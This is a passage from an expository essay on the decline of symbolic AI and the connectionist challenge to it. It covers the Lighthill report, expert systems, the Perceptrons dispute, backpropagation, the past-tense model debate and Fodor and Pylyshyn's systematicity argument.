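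Fodor's position is harder to judge. Language models are computers, and they often find the one relevant remark in a very long document, so relevance is not beyond computation in general. In 2000 he thought neural networks were no better placed than symbolic programs to solve the problem, and this now looks wrong. But training gives the models millions of small influences that act together, rather than hand-written rules applied to one sentence at a time, so anything in the text can affect how the model treats anything else. That is compatible with what Fodor said about local formal operations. However, if a network can find what is relevant without internal sentences, Fodor and other defenders of Mentalese have to explain what the sentences are for.

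## How far symbolic AI declined, and why

When symbolic AI declined depends on what you measure. British research funding became scarce after 1973, but membership of the main American AI group grew throughout the 1970s. The market for expert systems collapsed at the end of the 1980s, just as American curriculum guidelines made AI a core subject. Researchers cited symbolic work more than work on neural networks until about the early 1990s. Some kinds of symbolic program are more widely used today than ever.

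Figures for AI as a whole up to the late 1980s are a fair guide to symbolic AI, because the major textbooks covered almost nothing else. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), the historian Thomas Haigh notes that Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook.

### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, approached the mathematician James Lighthill about a review of AI. Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow and an outsider to AI. According to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), he worked on the review for 39 days and charged £491.40. The council published it in 1973 with four replies, which Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces.

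The review was less independent than it looked. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance. Haigh (2023) goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, writing that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

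He divided AI into three categories:

- A is advanced automation, which replaces people in specific tasks such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of chemicals.
- B is building robots, which for Lighthill included programs like SHRDLU that imitate a human ability without doing a useful job.
- C is computer-based research on the central nervous system, including psychology.

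Lighthill thought automation and brain research had clear aims and some respectable results. In his view, the only reason to treat them as one field was that building robots was supposed to connect them, and he judged that it had not. He predicted that over the next 25 years automation would move closer to engineering, and brain research closer to biology and psychology, until AI was no longer a single field.

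Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. General problem-solving programs had too many possibilities to search, and the programs that avoided this did so because people had given them detailed knowledge of one subject. Chess programs, for instance, scored positions using a method that came entirely from human experience. Lighthill greatly admired SHRDLU, but pointed out that it needed a large computer just to hold a slow conversation about blocks on a table.

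The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful or resembled the brain's. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which are only equipment for testing aerodynamic theories. Aerodynamics connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight. He thought that a general theory of intelligence would likewise connect automation with brain research, and that robots were a way to test it.

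The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, agreed that AI's main justification was what it could reveal about human thought, but wanted more attention to the mind's software and less to the brain's hardware. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, accepted Lighthill's conclusions and called AI "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. He also denied that AI had invented many of the programming ideas Sutherland credited to it.

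Sutherland and Michie had a good case against Lighthill's classification, since he defined basic research as a bridge and then criticized it for not being one. But they could not show him a general program that worked with a large body of knowledge. Lighthill reported that most people studying the subject expected no such program before the end of the twentieth century, and that expectation proved correct. He was less accurate about some particular tasks. He wrote that recognizing handwriting seemed "completely out of reach", but by about 1990 neural networks were reading handwritten postcodes.

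In a review of the Lighthill report, John McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he also listed faults that Lighthill had overlooked. He wrote that too many researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, meaning that they announced that a computer had done something new without explaining what made the program work. McCarthy had also bet £250 on how far computer chess would progress by 1978, and lost.

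Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" that lasted almost a decade among Britain's academic establishment, including the research council. The next big programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982. But research continued, and Edinburgh became a leading centre for the logic programming language Prolog during these years. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, although he was not a neutral witness.

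### Money and membership in the 1970s

The United States was different because most of its AI funding came from the military. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, reportedly paid for more than half of the world's AI research in the 1960s. MIT and Stanford received most of this money, without competitive review or any promise of specific results. In 1973, according to Haigh, Congress prohibited ARPA from funding research not directly related to military needs. Congress was worried about the Pentagon's power over universities, not about the combinatorial explosion.

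ARPA's speech understanding programme shows that funding can also end after a technical success. In 1971 the agency began a five-year effort to build programs that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. In 1976 Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon, met the main targets. It did so by accepting only sentences that fitted a narrow grammar, so users couldn't speak to it freely. ARPA declined to fund the follow-up programme the researchers wanted.

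Popular histories often describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low confidence, and blame it on Lighthill. Haigh argues that no such winter took place across the field. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists:

| | SIGART members |
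|---|---|
| 1969 | About half the 1973 figure |
| 1973 | 1,241 |
| Mid-1978 | 3,500 |

The group grew more than fivefold in nine years, while the ACM grew by less than half. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to the group. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books between 1970 and 1980.

This is good evidence that interest in AI was growing, but joining a group costs far less than running a laboratory. Haigh gives no figures for total spending on AI, so the leading laboratories may well have struggled while the field around them expanded. He thinks the story of a winter arose this way, because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) likewise warns that AI insiders wrote most of the field's histories.

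Judging by the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, AI lost prestige after 1975. Four symbolic AI researchers were among the winners of the first ten awards, the last two being Newell and Simon in 1975. No AI researcher won again until 1994, and the awards in between went largely to theorists who studied algorithms mathematically. Meanwhile, AI became a more standard part of teaching. The ACM's model curriculum offered it as an advanced option in 1968 and by 1991 included it among ten subjects for every computer science student, though with only nine hours of lectures.

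### The rise and fall of expert systems

The boom of the 1980s began with programs like MYCIN. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the part that reasons with rules. The result, EMYCIN, was a "shell" that people could fill with rules about another subject. A knowledge engineer would interview an expert, write rules, and run them on test cases. The engineer then traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that had caused it and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

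XCON was the best advertisement for expert systems. It worked out which components the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed to assemble each VAX computer a customer ordered. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Investors put money into companies that sold shells, consulting and computers built to run LISP, and one founder recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to appear every week.

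Governments joined in because they feared Japan, which had announced a large project on "fifth generation" computers. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response on the scale of the space shuttle. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose test cases included a self-driving military vehicle. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

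Drew McDermott had mocked his colleagues' "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. At a conference in 1984, he imagined that within five years the vehicles would fail, the companies would close, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research. He said some people called this possibility the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He thought it unlikely, but Haigh considers it a fair description of what happened by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money towards numerical computing.

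Not all expert systems failed, but they were expensive to keep up to date because every new component or change of policy could require new rules. Firms that had bought them to reduce their dependence on experts had to hire scarce and expensive specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which DEC could easily justify with savings of $40 million but a company that saved only $2 million could not.

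Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas at around the same time, and start-ups with university connections sold both. Relational databases became standard equipment in almost every large company, so exaggerated marketing and inexperienced start-ups can't fully explain why expert systems failed. A database company could sell the same program to a bank and a hospital, and their ordinary staff could enter the data. With an expert system, each customer had to repeat the hardest part of the work.

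The phrases "expert systems" and "artificial intelligence" were equally common in English-language books at their peak in the late 1980s. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often. During this decline, AI held a secure place in university teaching, and in South Korea both funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### The *Perceptrons* controversy

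Symbolic AI also lost ground to neural networks, which it had pushed aside two decades earlier. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, with money from the US Navy, developed perceptrons, simple networks that learned to classify patterns. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections can't compute certain simple functions. They had no comparable proof for networks with more layers, but they judged that extending the perceptron this way would be "sterile".

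In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran set out to test the usual story that people stopped working on neural networks because the book proved them a dead end. He interviewed people involved in the dispute in the United States in the autumn of 1989 and collected further recollections by letter. He concluded that the dispute was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

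On Olazaran's account, the mathematics alone could not have ended the dispute, because researchers could take the proofs either as evidence against neural networks in general or as a reason to find a way to train networks with more layers. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the harsher interpretation became the official history because symbolic AI had become an established institution, with its own funding and authorities. People rewrote that history when neural networks revived.

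The careers of some researchers support part of this. Nils Nilsson, who helped develop STRIPS, had published a book on learning machines in 1965. His group turned to symbolic planning for the robot Shakey before *Perceptrons* came out, so *Perceptrons* can't have caused their move. They had found for themselves that networks with several layers were hard to train.

Olazaran goes too far, however, when he says that technical superiority is only ever the result of a controversy's closure and so can't be its cause. If someone in 1970 had trained a network to read handwriting, it would have been much harder to dismiss the whole approach. The revival depended on a practical method for training networks with several layers. His interviews are also less reliable because he recorded them about twenty years after the dispute, at the height of the revival, when both sides had reasons to remember it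 in a particular way.

According to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, even Papert had by then conceded that neural networks had replaced AI as the favourite child of computational science. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark described symbolic AI as one of three main approaches, alongside connectionism and artificial life.

### Counting citations

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) tried to measure this rivalry in *Neurons spike back*. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for two sets of terms. The connectionist terms, which included "perceptron", "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network", returned 106,278 publications. The symbolic terms, which included "expert system", "theorem prover" and "LISP", returned 65,522. For each period they counted the cited publications in each group, adjusted the counts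 for the size of the database, and plotted the ratio between the two.

On their chart, connectionist work leads at first, symbolic work overtakes it during the 1960s and stays ahead until about the early 1990s, and connectionist work then regains the lead. They also mapped the hundred authors cited most in papers mentioning "artificial intelligence", linking authors who often appear in the same reference lists. The map splits into two clusters, so the two traditions largely cite their own members.

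A ratio can mislead, though, because the chart would show symbolic AI in steep decline even if citations of symbolic work doubled while those of neural networks grew tenfold. Many of the connectionist publications probably come from engineers who used a neural network as a tool, for example to forecast river levels, and took no position on how minds work.

The choice of search terms also affects the result. "Minimax", one of the symbolic terms, is a way of choosing moves in chess, but statisticians use the word for something else. The list also leaves out "semantic network", "production system" and "satisfiability", the last of which is the subject of a large and active branch of symbolic computing. A different list could move the crossover by some years, but it would probably not erase the enormous lead that neural networks have built up since 2010.

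### Why it declined

Dreyfus and other critics correctly predicted some of symbolic AI's difficulties, but that doesn't show that their criticism changed what researchers did. Good evidence would be a researcher's statement from the time giving the criticism as a reason for changing course, or a funder's records citing it. It would also help to find that people who had read the criticism changed course while similar people who hadn't read it did not.

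In slides for a talk on the history of AI, Haigh suggests that researchers turned to knowledge representation in the 1970s partly in response to Dreyfus and to Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a critic of AI. That is possible, but experience with programs explains the change just as well. Researchers were already building detailed chemical knowledge into DENDRAL in the 1960s, and in 1969 McCarthy and Hayes wrote about how to represent facts. Lighthill listed about fifty people whose writings or advice he had used, and Dreyfus isn't among them.

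Terry Winograd is a better example, because philosophy clearly changed his mind. He left AI research, admitted that his famous conversation with SHRDLU had been carefully scripted, and in 1986 published a book with Fernando Flores that drew on Martin Heidegger, the philosopher behind much of Dreyfus's critique. But one researcher's change of mind doesn't explain why a whole industry collapsed.

Broken promises did more damage. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organization in much less than 25 years. Claims like this attracted money, but they also made AI easy for Lighthill to criticize. However, Haigh points out that people made equally optimistic predictions about computer graphics and databases, and those technologies eventually exceeded them. Exaggeration hurt AI because its programs didn't catch up with the predictions.

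They failed to catch up largely because people had to write the knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's knowledge for Cyc would take about 2,000 years of human labour, or forty years for a team of fifty. DEC, with its 59 people, had the same problem on a smaller scale. This labour best explains why companies stopped buying expert systems.

Funders had the most influence on when symbolic AI declined. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that until the 1980s funders treated AI as a basic science and largely let researchers judge their own progress. When this approach disappointed them, they cut funding, and the field began to turn to benchmarks, shared tests on which systems compete for the best score. Benchmarks suited systems that learn from data, because having rules that people can read doesn't raise a program's score, and a learning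 system can often improve its score with more examples, without new hand-written rules.

Neural networks eventually overtook symbolic AI because computing became cheap and large collections of data became available, both of which Cardon and colleagues emphasize. These causes don't explain why the market for expert systems collapsed in the 1980s, because the neural networks of that time couldn't do XCON's job either. If computers had stopped improving in 1990, that market would still have shrunk, but symbolic AI might have led research for much longer.

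### What survived

Much of symbolic AI is still in use under other names. Haigh observes that whether people called work "AI" often depended more on who did it and who paid for it than on its technical content. A*, a search method from the Shakey project, now finds routes in maps and video games. In 1998, a group led by McDermott published PDDL, a standard language for planning problems in which actions have preconditions and effects much like those in STRIPS. Hospitals in many countries use SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary whose definitions rely on a description logic, a descendant of the semantic network.

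Satisfiability solvers are less well known but at least as important. A solver takes a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" and looks for a way to make it true. To check a chip design, engineers write a formula that can be made true exactly when the chip can give a wrong answer. If the solver proves that nothing makes the formula true, the design is free of that error. Solvers still face the combinatorial explosion, because finding a solution can take exponential time in the worst case, but modern ones handle many practical formulas with millions of variables.

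Proof checkers also grew out of this period. Robin Milner developed an influential one, LCF, at Stanford and then at Edinburgh in the 1970s, while British AI was supposedly in its winter. His work contributed to a Turing Award in 1991, which Haigh counts as a prize for theory. A proof checker works much like the whale program. It reads a proof as a series of expressions and accepts a step only if an explicit rule allows it.

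Proof checkers have become more valuable as neural networks have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. A proof checker verified the proof, so mathematicians didn't have to trust the agents' reasoning. They still had to make sure the formal statement expressed the problem they cared about, because a proof checker, like any formal system, doesn't use the meanings of its symbols.

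## Connectionism and learning without stored rules

A connectionist network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. Nobody writes rules for it like those a proof checker uses to check each step.

### Units and exclusive-or

A unit adds up what it receives and turns the total into an output. If the units connected to it have outputs y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the connections have weights w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and so on, its total input is

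x = w<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>y<sub>n</sub>

Many networks of the 1980s then used this function for the output:

y = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

The result is always between 0 and 1. For example, if a unit receives 1, 1 and 0 through weights of 2, −1 and 4, its total is 1 and its output is about 0.73. Simpler units are on when the total exceeds a threshold and otherwise off.

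One layer of such units can't compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A hall light with a switch at each end works this way, since it is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a single unit with threshold T controls the light. With both switches down, its total is 0 and it must stay off, so T is at least 0. Either switch alone must turn it on, so each weight is greater than T. But then the sum of the weights is also greater than T, so the unit wrongly turns on when both switches are up. No choice of weights avoids this. Limits of this kind were central to the *Perceptrons* controversy.

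Two extra units between the switches and the light solve the problem. Each receives input from both switches through weights of 1, but the first has a threshold of 0.5 and the second a threshold of 1.5. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the first unit's output through a weight of 1 and the second's through a weight of −1.

| Switches up | First unit (threshold 0.5) | Second unit (threshold 1.5) | Total at output | Light |
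|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | Off |

The first unit computes "or" and the second computes "and". Units like these, which are neither inputs nor outputs, are called hidden units.

### Backpropagation

These weights were easy to choose by hand, but a useful network may have thousands or billions of them. Training a single layer is fairly simple because the examples show what each output unit should do, but they don't show what a hidden unit should do.

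Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a way to train hidden units. The network first computes its outputs for an example, and the procedure measures the error E, which is half the sum of the squared differences between these outputs and the correct ones. It then works out how much E would change if each weight increased slightly. It does this for the last layer first. A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds, so the procedure can use their results to calculate the hidden unit's effect, and so on back to the inputs. Finally, it changes every weight by

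Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, then ∂E/∂w is 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the procedure lowers that weight by 0.02. It repeats this many times. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently found variants of the same method.

In one test, a network had to detect whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical. With a row of only two, this is the opposite of exclusive-or. Without being given a method, the network learned the task with two hidden units after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The weights from the three inputs on one side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and those from their mirror images were the same with the opposite sign. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical row therefore add up to zero. Those from any other row do not, because no two combinations of 1, 2 and 4 have the same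 sum.

Backpropagation doesn't guarantee the best possible weights, since it can stop at a point where every small change increases the network's error. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this was rarely a problem in practice.

### Below the level of symbols

Another of their networks learned two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. It had an input unit for each of 24 people and each of 12 relationships. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, it had to turn on the output units for Colin's two aunts. The 24 units for people fed into six hidden units. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right.

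The researchers found that one of the six hidden units mainly distinguished English people from Italians, another coded a person's generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. Colin had a distributed representation, a pattern over all six units, each of which also helped to represent everyone else. The LISP symbol COLIN has no more in common with the symbol for his sister than with any other symbol, but in the network similar people have similar patterns, so what it learns about one of them carries over to the others. The test used only four facts, but it shows how the network can generalize without a rule about aunts.

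Smolensky built a general theory on representations like these. He held that the actual processing takes place at a "subsymbolic" level, where many numerical constraints act at once and any of them can be outweighed by the rest. Rules describe their combined effect at a higher level. The system can look as if it is applying these rules one after another, but its behavior typically deviates from them.

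Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this only divides representations into smaller parts. Classical theorists had long analysed speech sounds and word meanings into features, so they could accept that thought has very small parts. Schank's ATRANS, for example, is more basic than GIVE, but it is still a symbol. This is a good answer to the claim about size, but it doesn't address Smolensky's other claim, that rules describe the process only approximately.

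For years, studies of large networks seemed to support the view that individual units, or neurons, mean little by themselves. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Recent work has made this view much less convincing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if you count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons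 and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron was active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron made the word "John" more likely in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results count against part of Smolensky's picture. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic, which is a concept people use consciously rather than a feature below that level. But processing is still spread over many units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 models need for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A Titanic neuron also doesn't make a network Classical. Fodor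 and Pylyshyn's example of a non-Classical network had a node with a single clear meaning, "A&B", but no expression with A as a part.

### From "went" to "goed" and back

Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". The usual explanation was that they first memorize a few verbs, then discover the rule of adding "-ed" and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions. Children also add "-ed" to invented verbs they can't have memorized. If you tell them somebody likes to "rick", they often say he "ricked" yesterday.

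*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) set out to show that a network could go through these stages without containing the rule. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the network to a honeycomb, whose regular shape results from balls of wax pressing against each other. A rule can describe the shape, but it isn't stored anywhere in the wax.

The network had to receive verbs as patterns of ones and zeros, so Rumelhart and McClelland divided each verb into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the beginning and end of the word as sounds. "Came" has the sounds *k*, *ay* and *m*, so its groups are start-*k*-*ay*, *k*-*ay*-*m* and *ay*-*m*-end. Each group turned on 16 of the 460 input units. For example, one of these units stood for a vowel between two consonants that stop the air in the mouth. They also turned on units for similar groups to help the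 network generalize.

The network had 460 output units for the past tense, and every input unit was connected to every output unit, for a total of 211,600 weights. It had no hidden units and didn't use backpropagation. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the program added 1 to its weights from all the active inputs. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the program subtracted 1 from those weights.

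Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, each presented ten times. The researchers then added 410 less common verbs, of which 334 were regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. The network did well on the first ten verbs, but after the others were added, forms like "goed" were stronger than the correct forms from about the 11th round to the 30th. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the verbs it had been trained on.

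The errors appeared because all the verbs shared the same weights. Training on hundreds of regular verbs pushed the weights towards adding "-ed" to almost anything, which temporarily overrode what the network had learned about "go". Once the network got most of the regular verbs right, they caused few further changes, so training on the irregular verbs could gradually adjust the weights towards the correct irregular forms.

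Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs it had never seen. It got more than 90% of the sound features right. This measure is lenient, because guessing would get half of the features right and a single wrong one can spoil a word. In a stricter test, the network could produce any string of sounds. The correct past tense was among its answers for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, and was the only answer for 48. The network also learned some of the patterns among irregular verbs, and gave both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling". A few answers were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

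### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988, the linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model for making precise predictions, but listed eight objections and concluded that the facts about language are good evidence for rules.

The network cannot represent some words. Going by spelling, "banana" contains the groups start-*b*-*a*, *b*-*a*-*n*, *a*-*n*-*a*, *n*-*a*-*n* and *n*-*a*-end. "Bananana" contains the same groups with more repetitions, and a unit that is already on can't register a repetition. This matters because some languages make new words by repeating part of an old one. Pinker and Prince also objected that the model can learn rules found in no human language, and that it fails to master the English past tense, which was its task.

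The network receives only the sounds of a verb, so "ring" and "wring" are identical inputs. But a speaker says that she rang a bell, wrung out a towel and ringed a word in red ink. These verbs all sound the same in the present tense, so the choice of past tense must depend on which verb it is.

*Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014), a sympathetic review of the debate, describes two further problems. People readily turn a strange invented verb like "ploamph" into "ploamphed" because the rule applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like, but the network relies on similarity to verbs it knows. The timing of the network's "goed" errors also depended on the sudden jump from 10 verbs to 420, whereas a later study of children found that such errors were unrelated to changes in what their parents said to them.

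Pinker's alternative uses two mechanisms, a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones. One piece of evidence is that a verb's frequency strongly affects how people produce irregular past tenses but has little or no effect on regular ones.

Rumelhart and McClelland had already admitted that their training schedule exaggerated the change in a child's vocabulary, though they thought children's vocabularies do grow quite abruptly. They also pointed out that children don't apply the rule perfectly. In a classic experiment, children in kindergarten and first grade gave the regular form of invented verbs only 51% of the time. This is a fair defence of the network for making mistakes, but not for mistakes like "membled" as the past tense of "mail", which a child who didn't know the right form would be unlikely to make.

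Later networks dealt with many of the objections. Researchers replaced the groups of three sounds with better codes, added hidden layers, and found that a network can make temporary errors on particular verbs even when its list of verbs never changes. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network that reads a verb and produces its past tense one sound at a time, so it can distinguish "banana" from "bananana". It formed the past tense of nearly all new regular verbs correctly. But Maria Corkery and colleagues soon found that copies of such a network with different random starting weights produced different past tenses for invented verbs, and matched people's preferences less well than an older model based on rules.

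Today's language models easily produce "ploamphed", and can use the rest of the sentence to choose between "rang", "wrung" and "ringed". This refutes the claim that a network can't form past tenses unless somebody programs the rule. It is weaker evidence about how children learn. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models learn from trillions of words, while a person learns from an estimated 10 million to 100 million. The models' training text also includes grammar books that state the rule.

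Seidenberg and Plaut consider it unclear who won the debate, but they credit the 1986 model with making researchers pay much more attention to the statistics of the language children hear.

### Arguments from the brain

Connectionists also argued that their networks are more like brains. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made the "100-step" argument that neurons are too slow for the long series of steps an ordinary AI program takes. A network can do a lot in a few steps. For example, the past-tense model used up to 211,600 weights to produce an answer, but the signals crossed only one layer of connections.

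The second argument is that brains, like networks, tolerate damage. Suppose 100 active inputs each add 1 to a unit's total, and the unit's threshold is 50. If ten of the inputs die, the total is still 90 and the unit still turns on. A LISP program with one symbol deleted, however, may not run. Large modern networks are similarly robust. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

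The third argument is that brains, like networks, learn from examples.

Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that these arguments concern how the brain implements a symbol system, not whether it has one. The network for the hall light shows why a network can implement such a system. Computers use exclusive-or to add binary numbers, and with enough units for "and", "or" and "not" you could build a whole computer and run LISP on it. Rumelhart and McClelland agreed that networks can implement a Turing machine. Storing each symbol in many places could make such a computer tolerate damage, and running many operations at once could make it faster.

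Some connectionists had worked on implementing symbols. Rumelhart had built semantic networks with Donald Norman in the 1970s, and in 1981 Geoffrey Hinton, a co-inventor of backpropagation, described how to run semantic networks on parallel hardware. David Touretzky built a network that carried out parts of LISP, and he and Hinton built another that applied production rules. Pinker and Prince called this approach "implementational connectionism" and contrasted it with "eliminative" connectionism, which holds that rules are at best a rough summary of what a network does. They also allowed for a middle position, that networks might lead researchers to symbols and operations very different from the familiar ones. The lack of visible rules in a network doesn't settle which position is right, because a computer's circuit diagram doesn't show any rules either.

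The Classical reply is convincing about speed and damage, but less so about learning. Backpropagation changes the weights slightly after each error. It doesn't state a hypothesis, which Fodor thought a learner must do, and the family-tree network developed a unit that represented a person's generation, a concept nobody had supplied. If people learn this way, Fodor's account is wrong about how they think, and not only about what their brains are made of. But a network's resemblance to a brain doesn't show that people learn as it does. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986 that backpropagation in its current form was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

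## Systematicity and whether networks can explain it

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument against connectionism starts from the observation that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that a network, however it learns, can have this property only by luck or by implementing a Classical system.

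### The phrase book

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast two ways of knowing a language. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can say the other, because they know the words and how to combine them. Thought seems to work the same way, since we don't find people who can think only a handful of unrelated thoughts.

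The argument then goes like this:

1. Thought is systematic. A mind that can think one thought can also think its rearrangements.
2. This is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Classical architecture explains it. The expressions for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same constituents, so a machine that can build one can build the other.
4. Connectionist architecture doesn't explain it. A network can have a node for the first thought and no node for the second.
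5. A designer can decide to include both nodes, but that doesn't explain why every natural mind turns out this way. The only known mechanism that would ensure it is Classical architecture.
6. So a network either leaves systematicity unexplained or implements a Classical system.

They say the same about inference. If you infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", you will also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". A Classical machine uses one operation for both, but nothing in a network of separate nodes links the two inferences. You could therefore build a network that draws the inference from premises with two or four names but not three, or only from premises it acquired on a particular day.

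### How systematic are people?

The first premise is hard to deny for simple thoughts like the ones about John and Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that it also holds for animals. If you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you should be able to teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They allowed for exceptions, such as the shape of a predator, which an animal might recognize as an unanalysed whole. *Systematicity redux* (2009), a defence of the premise, reports that some critics denied that thought is systematic and others said they did not understand the claim.

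Inference is a weaker example of systematicity. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge whether arguments were logically valid. People accepted 89% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones, although the arguments had the same form. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that similar inferences go together "pretty generally", so they could blame the difference on prejudice or inattention and say that the underlying ability is systematic. That is a reasonable defence, but a connectionist can defend a network the same way. Griffiths and colleagues point out that world knowledge also interferes with language models' judgments of validity.

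Some philosophers think systematicity needs no explanation because thought is systematic by definition. On their view, we wouldn't say that a creature thinks John loves Mary unless it could also think that Mary loves John. Lormand (1991) gives a good reply in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*. We can call a state a "pseudothought" if it is just like a thought except that the creature can't think the rearrangements. The definition of thought doesn't explain why people have so many thoughts and no pseudothoughts.

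### Does Classical architecture guarantee it?

The third premise has a gap, because a system can be Classical without being systematic. Suppose the only sentence-building rule in a LISP program puts JOHN right after the verb. The program can write (LOVES JOHN MARY) but not (LOVES MARY JOHN). It is still Classical, because its expressions have constituents and its operations respond to them. MYCIN, in which ROD can only be a value, has a similar limitation. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has developed this objection at length. Classical architecture explains systematicity only if we add that the rules are general, so that any name can go wherever another name can.

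Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that general rules are the natural choice, because a rule for all names is simpler than a rule with exceptions. They also cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of giving phrases one internal structure as subjects and another as objects. This suggests that children learn general rules. It also makes the Classical explanation better than one that adds a new node for every rearrangement, but it does not provide the guarantee they demand from connectionists.

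### What is wrong with implementing?

Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to networks as a theory of how the brain implements a Classical mind. They compare such a theory to a molecular model of rocks, whose builders don't claim to have a new geology without rocks and rivers. If networks only implement symbols, psychologists can mostly ignore them.

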